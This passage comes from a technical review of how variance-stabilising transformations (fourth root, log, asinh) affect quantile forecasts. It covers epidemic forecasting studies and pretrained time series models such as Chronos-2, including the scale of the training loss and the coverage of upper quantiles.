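| Flat baseline | 48.5 | 67.9 | 28.2% | 88.8% |

Removing the fourth root raised the WIS by 2.6% and hardly changed the coverage of the 95% interval. Reducing the training data worsened the forecasts far more. The transformation may have mattered little because the trees could use the latest rate as a predictor, and so learn more widely spaced quantiles for higher rates on either scale. Dividing by population and rescaling each state's series had also removed much of the difference in level between states.

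The untransformed version scored slightly worse even though the WIS was computed on the raw scale, so it is not always best to compute the training loss on the same scale as the score. With few past seasons, large outbreaks can dominate a raw-scale fit and make it noisier, which may worsen the score more than matching the scales improves it.

The coverage figures are two-sided, so they do not show whether the transformation moved the upper quantiles. In the real-time forecasts, which combined the trees with other models, the upper quantiles were fairly well calibrated and the lower ones were too low. Ray and colleagues tested a single season and compared the fourth root with no transformation, not with a log.

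### Transformations within temporal hierarchies

Shandross, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting COVID-19 with Temporal Hierarchies and Ensemble Methods*, varied the transformation within a different kind of model, a temporal hierarchy. They used it to forecast daily COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States up to 28 days ahead. The method adds the daily values into longer periods, fits a separate time series model to each period length, and adjusts the forecasts so that the daily ones add up to the weekly ones. The longer periods can reveal a trend that weekend reporting obscures in the daily data.

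They built seven hierarchies, with longest periods from 1 to 12 weeks, and fitted each one both with a fourth-root transformation and without any transformation. They did the same with ordinary time series models. They chose the best candidates on earlier data and tested them on data from November 2021 to October 2022, which included the huge Omicron wave. The best hierarchical model ranked second or third among 14 models, depending on the comparison. That ranking reflects both the hierarchy and the transformation, so it does not measure the effect of the fourth root alone.

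Shandross and colleagues took fourth roots before building the hierarchy, so the hierarchy sums transformed values instead of admissions. For example, two days with 16 and 256 admissions have fourth roots of 2 and 4, which sum to 6. The fourth roots for two days with 81 admissions each also sum to 6, but the first pair has 272 admissions in total and the second has 162. Forecasts that add up on the transformed scale therefore may not add up in original units.

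Shandross and colleagues adjusted the limits of each prediction interval as if they were point forecasts, but quantiles do not generally add up. A week in which every day reaches its 97.5% quantile is much rarer than 1 in 40 unless the days move together perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that their intervals are not consistent across period lengths, but they found no worrying drop in coverage.

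### Growth and peaks

Early in an epidemic wave, each group of infected people infects a larger group, so the count grows by a roughly constant factor. Its logarithm follows a nearly straight line, so a simple log-scale model can project the growth correctly. A straight line on the raw scale adds the same number of cases every week and soon predicts too few.

Epidemic growth slows as people become immune or change their behaviour. In the simplest epidemic model, if each infected person would infect 1.5 others in a fully susceptible population, infections peak once a third of the population has caught the disease. The recent growth factor provides little information about this coming slowdown, and forecasts that project it forward overshoot.

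The table shows four-week-ahead forecasts made at two points in an epidemic wave. In the early case, the weekly count has just risen from 200 to 300, and it keeps growing by half each week. Near the peak, the count has just risen from 8,187 to 10,000, a log change of 0.2. The weekly log change then falls by 0.1 each week, so the count peaks at 11,052 and returns to 8,187. Every method except the one in the fourth row repeats the latest weekly change on its own scale.

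| Method | Early in the wave | Near the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scale | 700 | 17,251 |
| Fourth root | 1,106 | 20,398 |
| Log | 1,519 | 22,255 |
| Log, with growth halving each week | 439 | 12,062 |
| Outcome | 1,519 | 8,187 |

The log forecast is exactly right early on and has the largest error near the peak. Halving the growth each week removes most of the overshoot but misses most of the early rise. No transformation solves this problem, because the forecaster needs to know when growth will slow.

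The error near the peak affects every quantile. Suppose the forecaster allows for a normal error in the weekly growth rate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and assumes the error is the same in all four weeks. The log forecast's 95% interval then runs from about 10,200 to 48,700. The outcome falls below this interval, and the upper limit is more than four times the peak. Widening the interval would cover the outcome but raise the upper limit further. It would be better to give some probability to slower growth, which lengthens the lower tail without raising the upper one.

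The influenza challenge included a rough test of extending recent trends. One baseline projected the changes of the past few weeks, using both untransformed and square-root data, while another kept the median at the latest value. Projecting the trend improved the distribution more than the central forecast. The trend baseline's WIS was 43.9, against 48.5 for the flat baseline, while the absolute errors of their medians were 67.0 and 67.9.

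Flusion could learn about peaks from past seasons. The week of the season and the number of weeks before or after Christmas, when influenza often peaks, were among its most important predictors. It captured the early rise better than the challenge's combined forecast in several states, including Florida, California and New York, and was slightly better at predicting the decline after the late December peak. It did less well when the season departed from the usual pattern. In early February 2024, it predicted continued declines in New York, Pennsylvania and Michigan, but admissions there rose to a second peak.

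## Pretrained forecasting models that compress large values

A pretrained time series model is a single neural network trained on many series from unrelated fields. It can produce quantile forecasts from the history of a new series without being refitted. Several leading models apply the inverse hyperbolic sine (asinh) to every series, so many users now transform their data without choosing to.

### The pipeline

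*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential forecasting model from Amazon. The model has 120 million parameters and takes up to 8,192 past values as input. It handles each series in five steps.

1. Calculate the mean m and standard deviation s of the visible history.
2. Transform each value y into z = asinh((y − m)/s).
3. Predict 21 quantiles of z for each future period: 1%, every multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%, and 99%.
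4. During training, compute the pinball loss between these quantiles and the transformed outcomes.
5. When forecasting, return each quantile to original units as m + s × sinh(z).

The developers took the asinh transform partly from electricity price forecasting. They use it to stabilise the variance and limit the influence of outliers on the loss.

Assuming normal errors after an asinh transformation fixes the shape of the upper tail. Chronos-2 predicts each quantile directly, so its tail can take other shapes. The transformation still determines how much an error in a transformed quantile changes the forecast on the original scale. The table shows this for a series whose history has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50.

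| Transformed quantile | Original units | Effect of adding 0.2 to the transformed quantile |
|---|---|---|
| −1.44 | 0 | +21 |
| 0 | 100 | +10 |
| 1 | 159 | +17 |
| 2 | 281 | +42 |
| 3 | 601 | +111 |

An error of 0.2 on the transformed scale moves the forecast by about 10 near the mean and by about 42 when the transformed quantile is 2. On a log scale, the same error would raise any forecast by 22%. With this transformation, it raises a forecast of 281 by 15% and one of 601 by 19%, so the transformation behaves more like a log as values rise.

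Pinball loss on the transformed values still targets the right quantile, but it changes the weight of each miss. A miss of one unit counts in proportion to 1/√(s² + (y − m)²), which in the example is 1/50 at a value of 100, 1/188 at 281 and 1/112 at zero. Misses near the historical mean therefore get the most weight, whereas log-scale loss gives the most weight to misses near zero. A gauge that sometimes sticks at 0.1 instead of 1 greatly changed the log-scale forecast in an earlier example, but it would make almost no difference here.

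When asinh is applied to raw prices, the amount of compression depends on the units. Dividing by the standard deviation first also removes that dependence, so the compression depends instead on how much the series has varied. Suppose sales have varied around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, and then jump to 1,200. The jump is 20 standard deviations, which asinh compresses strongly, to 3.7. In logs, the same jump is only 0.18.

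The 97.5% quantile is not among Chronos-2's 21 levels, so a forecaster who needs it has to interpolate between the 95% and 99% quantiles. For a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 and σ = 0.5, those two quantiles are 228 and 320. A straight line between them gives 285 at the 97.5% level, but the true value is 266. About 1.8% of outcomes would exceed 285, instead of the intended 2.5%.

### Forecasts below zero

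This pipeline can produce negative forecasts. In the example, any transformed quantile below −1.44 is negative in original units, and −1.6 becomes −19. The network's inputs also don't directly show that the series is positive. For a single series without other predictors, they are only the transformed values, their positions in time and markers for missing data. Subtracting 100 from every past value would leave these inputs unchanged, so the forecasts would also fall by exactly 100.

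A log-scale model treats a rise from 10 to 20 as a doubling and a rise from 110 to 120 as a 9% increase. Chronos-2 cannot distinguish the two rises by their level, although it can learn from the history that larger values have tended to come with larger changes.

Google's TimesFM-3, Mistral's Timestral and some other recent models replace negative quantiles with zero. One version does this only for series with no negative values in their history. This leaves positive upper quantiles unchanged but, as with linear quantile regression, doesn't calibrate the lower quantiles of a strictly positive series.

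### Turning asinh on and off

Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026) test the transformation most directly, in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each block of values from the blocks before it. Their model had 300 million parameters, and its training data combined two large collections of real series with synthetic ones.

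They compared calculating the mean and standard deviation from the whole window, from its first eight blocks, and from all the values up to the current block. The whole-window version leaks information about later values into the inputs during training. They trained each version with and without asinh and tested all six on about 115,000 series, with histories of 128, 256 and 512 values and horizons of 32 to 512 steps.

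The table gives average ranks on one of the study's four error measures, for histories of 256 values. A rank of 1 is best and 6 is worst.

| Source of mean and standard deviation | Without asinh | With asinh |
|---|---|---|
| First eight blocks | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Whole window | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| All values up to the current block | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Adding asinh helped when the statistics were updated along the series and hurt when they were computed only from its start. The harm may arise because sinh, which reverses asinh, enlarges errors when a series has moved far from its early level. Suppose the first eight blocks have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and the series later reaches 200. An error of 0.2 in the network's output then moves the forecast by 1 without asinh and by about 22 with it. The version that combined asinh with early statistics also had the highest and most variable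 training loss.

The study's measures include pinball loss averaged over quantile levels, but not coverage. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* reports that Vilhes and colleagues also converted the predictions back to original units before computing the training loss. Their results therefore cover asinh as a transformation of the network's inputs and outputs, but not Chronos-2's practice of computing the loss on transformed values.

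### A standard network with the same transformation

In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the success of pretrained models comes from their special designs. They trained a standard transformer on public and synthetic data, transforming the values with Chronos-2's standardisation and asinh and predicting 99 quantile levels from 1% to 99%. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, the model's CRPS was statistically indistinguishable from that of Chronos-2 and two other leading models.

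In their main experiments, they varied the training data, the length of the history and how they masked values during training, but always used asinh. The table gives the CRPS as a fraction of the CRPS for a forecast that repeats the last season.

| Change | CRPS before | CRPS after |
|---|---|---|
| History of 8,192 values instead of 2,048 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| Hiding runs of eight blocks instead of single blocks | 0.514 | 0.480 |
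| Hiding 40% of the data instead of 20% | 0.484 | 0.480 |

The training data for these versions overlapped with 23 of the 97 tasks, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing the versions with each other. In those comparisons, training choices unrelated to the transformation changed the CRPS by 4% to 7%. Published models usually differ in several such choices, so a model with asinh could beat one without it because of those other differences.

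A version of the standard network trained without the overlapping GIFT-Eval data scored 0.556 on TIME, and Chronos-2 scored 0.549. TIME is a benchmark of 98 tasks, none of which overlapped with either model's training data.

### Which scale the training loss should use

A developer can rescale the inputs and still compute the loss in the original units. Series with a larger spread then have more influence on the network, much as periods with high values have more influence on a raw-scale fit.

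With asinh, computing the loss in original units also changes how errors are weighted within a series. A small change in the transformed quantile z moves the forecast by s × cosh(z) times as much. If the history's standard deviation s is 50, this factor is 50 at the mean (z = 0) and 188 at z = 2. Errors in high forecasts therefore have much more influence on a loss in original units. Chronos-2 removes that extra influence by computing its loss on transformed values.

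*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* surveys 24 pretrained models. It finds that 14 compute the loss in original units and 7 compute it on rescaled values, but it doesn't determine which the other 3 do. To compare the two approaches, the researchers trained four model designs both ways on the same data in the same order, and repeated each run with four random seeds.

The table shows results for a small version of Chronos-2 with 27.9 million parameters. The model kept asinh in both cases, so only the scale of the loss changed. MASE is the absolute error of the median divided by the average error of a seasonal forecast on past data. WQL is twice the summed pinball loss divided by the summed size of the outcomes, averaged over quantile levels. Lower values are better for both metrics.

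| Test data | MASE, loss in original units | MASE, loss on transformed values | WQL, loss in original units | WQL, loss on transformed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 competition | 2.388 | 1.879 | 0.119 | 0.133 |
| M3 competition | 1.963 | 1.608 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| M4 competition | 2.294 | 1.845 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Tourism | 2.816 | 2.350 | 0.113 | 0.086 |
| Favorita shop sales | 0.862 | 0.816 | 0.326 | 0.297 |
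| GIFT-Eval, short horizons | 1.782 | 1.495 | 0.320 | 0.285 |

Across all four designs, training on transformed values lowered MASE in all 24 comparisons and WQL in 21. The WQL result might be unexpected, because WQL adds up losses in original units and large series therefore dominate it. M1 was an exception, with WQL 12% higher after training on transformed values. In the earlier test of the Flusion influenza model, training in original units did not give the better score either.

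The other three designs, which don't use asinh, also improved, so equal weighting of series probably explains at least part of the gain. For Chronos-2, the experiment cannot separate that effect from the change in weights within each series. Changing the scale of the loss had a much smaller effect on five conventional neural networks trained on smaller collections, lowering their MASE by 1.9% and their WQL by 1.1% on average.

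None of these scores measures how the loss affects the 99% quantile when a series is high, where log-scale loss did worse in an earlier example.

### Coverage at the 99% level

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the calibration of five pretrained models on six collections of series, including shop sales, blood glucose, crime and patents. Their main measure averages the gap between stated and observed coverage over nine levels from 10% to 90%. The average gap was close to or below 5 percentage points for the pretrained models, except on the patent data, and was generally smaller than for two conventional models.

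A gap of this size would be much more serious at higher quantiles. At the 90% level, 15% of outcomes could exceed the forecast instead of 10%. At the 97.5% level, the share would triple from 2.5% to 7.5%.

Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) tested higher levels in *t0*. Their model, t0-alpha, follows Chronos-2's pipeline but scales each past value using only the observations up to that point. It predicts only the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. If a user requests a level above 90%, the software returns the 90% quantile.

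On GIFT-Eval, the requested 99% quantile covered only 89.3% of outcomes, so outcomes exceeded it more than ten times as often as intended. For quantiles between 10% and 90%, though, coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level.

The failure comes from the missing output levels, because back-transformation does not change coverage. Meyer and colleagues confirmed this by adding exponential tails to the same forecasts without retraining the network. Coverage of the 99% quantile rose to 98.4%, and pinball loss at that level fell by almost half.

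They also compared several models on 12 of the tasks. TiRex, like t0-alpha, returns its 90% quantile when a higher one is requested. Toto draws 256 samples from a predicted distribution and computes the quantiles from them.

| Model | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 99% | Coverage of central 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | 88.9% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| t0-alpha, exponential tails | 93.7% | 97.6% | 79.8% |
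| Chronos-2 | 94.7% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| TiRex | 89.3% | 89.3% | 79.4% |
| Toto | 93.0% | 97.6% | 78.3% |

Chronos-2 uses asinh and was closest to the stated level at both 95% and 99%, probably because it learns those quantiles in training. Its central 80% interval was too narrow because its 10% quantile was too high. On average, 15.8% of outcomes fell at or below that quantile and 74.4% fell inside the interval, so 90.2% fell at or below the 90% quantile.

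Two widely used benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench, average the pinball loss over the nine quantile levels from 10% to 90%, so a model can rank first on both without being able to forecast a 99% quantile.

### Extending the tail after training

Meyer and colleagues added an exponential tail to t0-alpha's upper quantiles that passes through the 75% and 90% quantiles. In an exponential tail, the quantile rises by a fixed amount each time the probability of exceeding it falls by a given factor. That probability falls by a factor of 2.5 between the 75% and 90% quantiles and by a factor of 10 between the 90% and 99% quantiles, so the second gap is log 10/log 2.5, or about 2.51, times as large as the first.

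For a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 and σ = 0.5, the 75% and 90% quantiles are 140 and 190. Extrapolating from them with an exponential tail in original units gives a 99% quantile of about 315, close to the true value of 320. Doing the same on the asinh scale and transforming back gives about 530, if the history has the distribution's mean of 113 and standard deviation of 60. An exponential tail on the asinh scale becomes a power law in original units, which is much too heavy here. The choice of scale can therefore matter more when a forecaster extrapolates the quantiles than when the network predicts them directly.

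### Evidence for positive series

An extended version of *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with others that can forecast extreme quantiles, using the wider 90%, 95% and 98% intervals on three benchmarks. Chronos-2 came first in 23 of 24 comparisons of interval scores and coverage errors. The upper ends of these intervals are the 95%, 97.5% and 99% quantiles, but coverage is two-sided, so it combines misses above and below the interval.

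The extended study also includes positive series. Chronos-2 had a better WIS than the combined forecast of specialist teams for respiratory infections in 31 European countries, at horizons beyond one week. For river flows in 1,582 German catchments, it matched a specialised group of neural networks on a measure based on squared error, after further training on local data. Neither evaluation tests the upper quantiles separately or compares asinh with another transformation.

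No published test seems to compare upper-quantile coverage on positive series for the same model pretrained with and without asinh. Such a test would need only modest compute, since Wen and colleagues could train their standard network, which already predicts a 99% quantile, in about 6.5 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. A researcher could train that network both ways and count the outcomes above the 99% quantile in series that never fall to zero, separately for periods when the series is high and when it is low. A third version trained on logs would show whether asinh loses anything by ignoring where zero lies.
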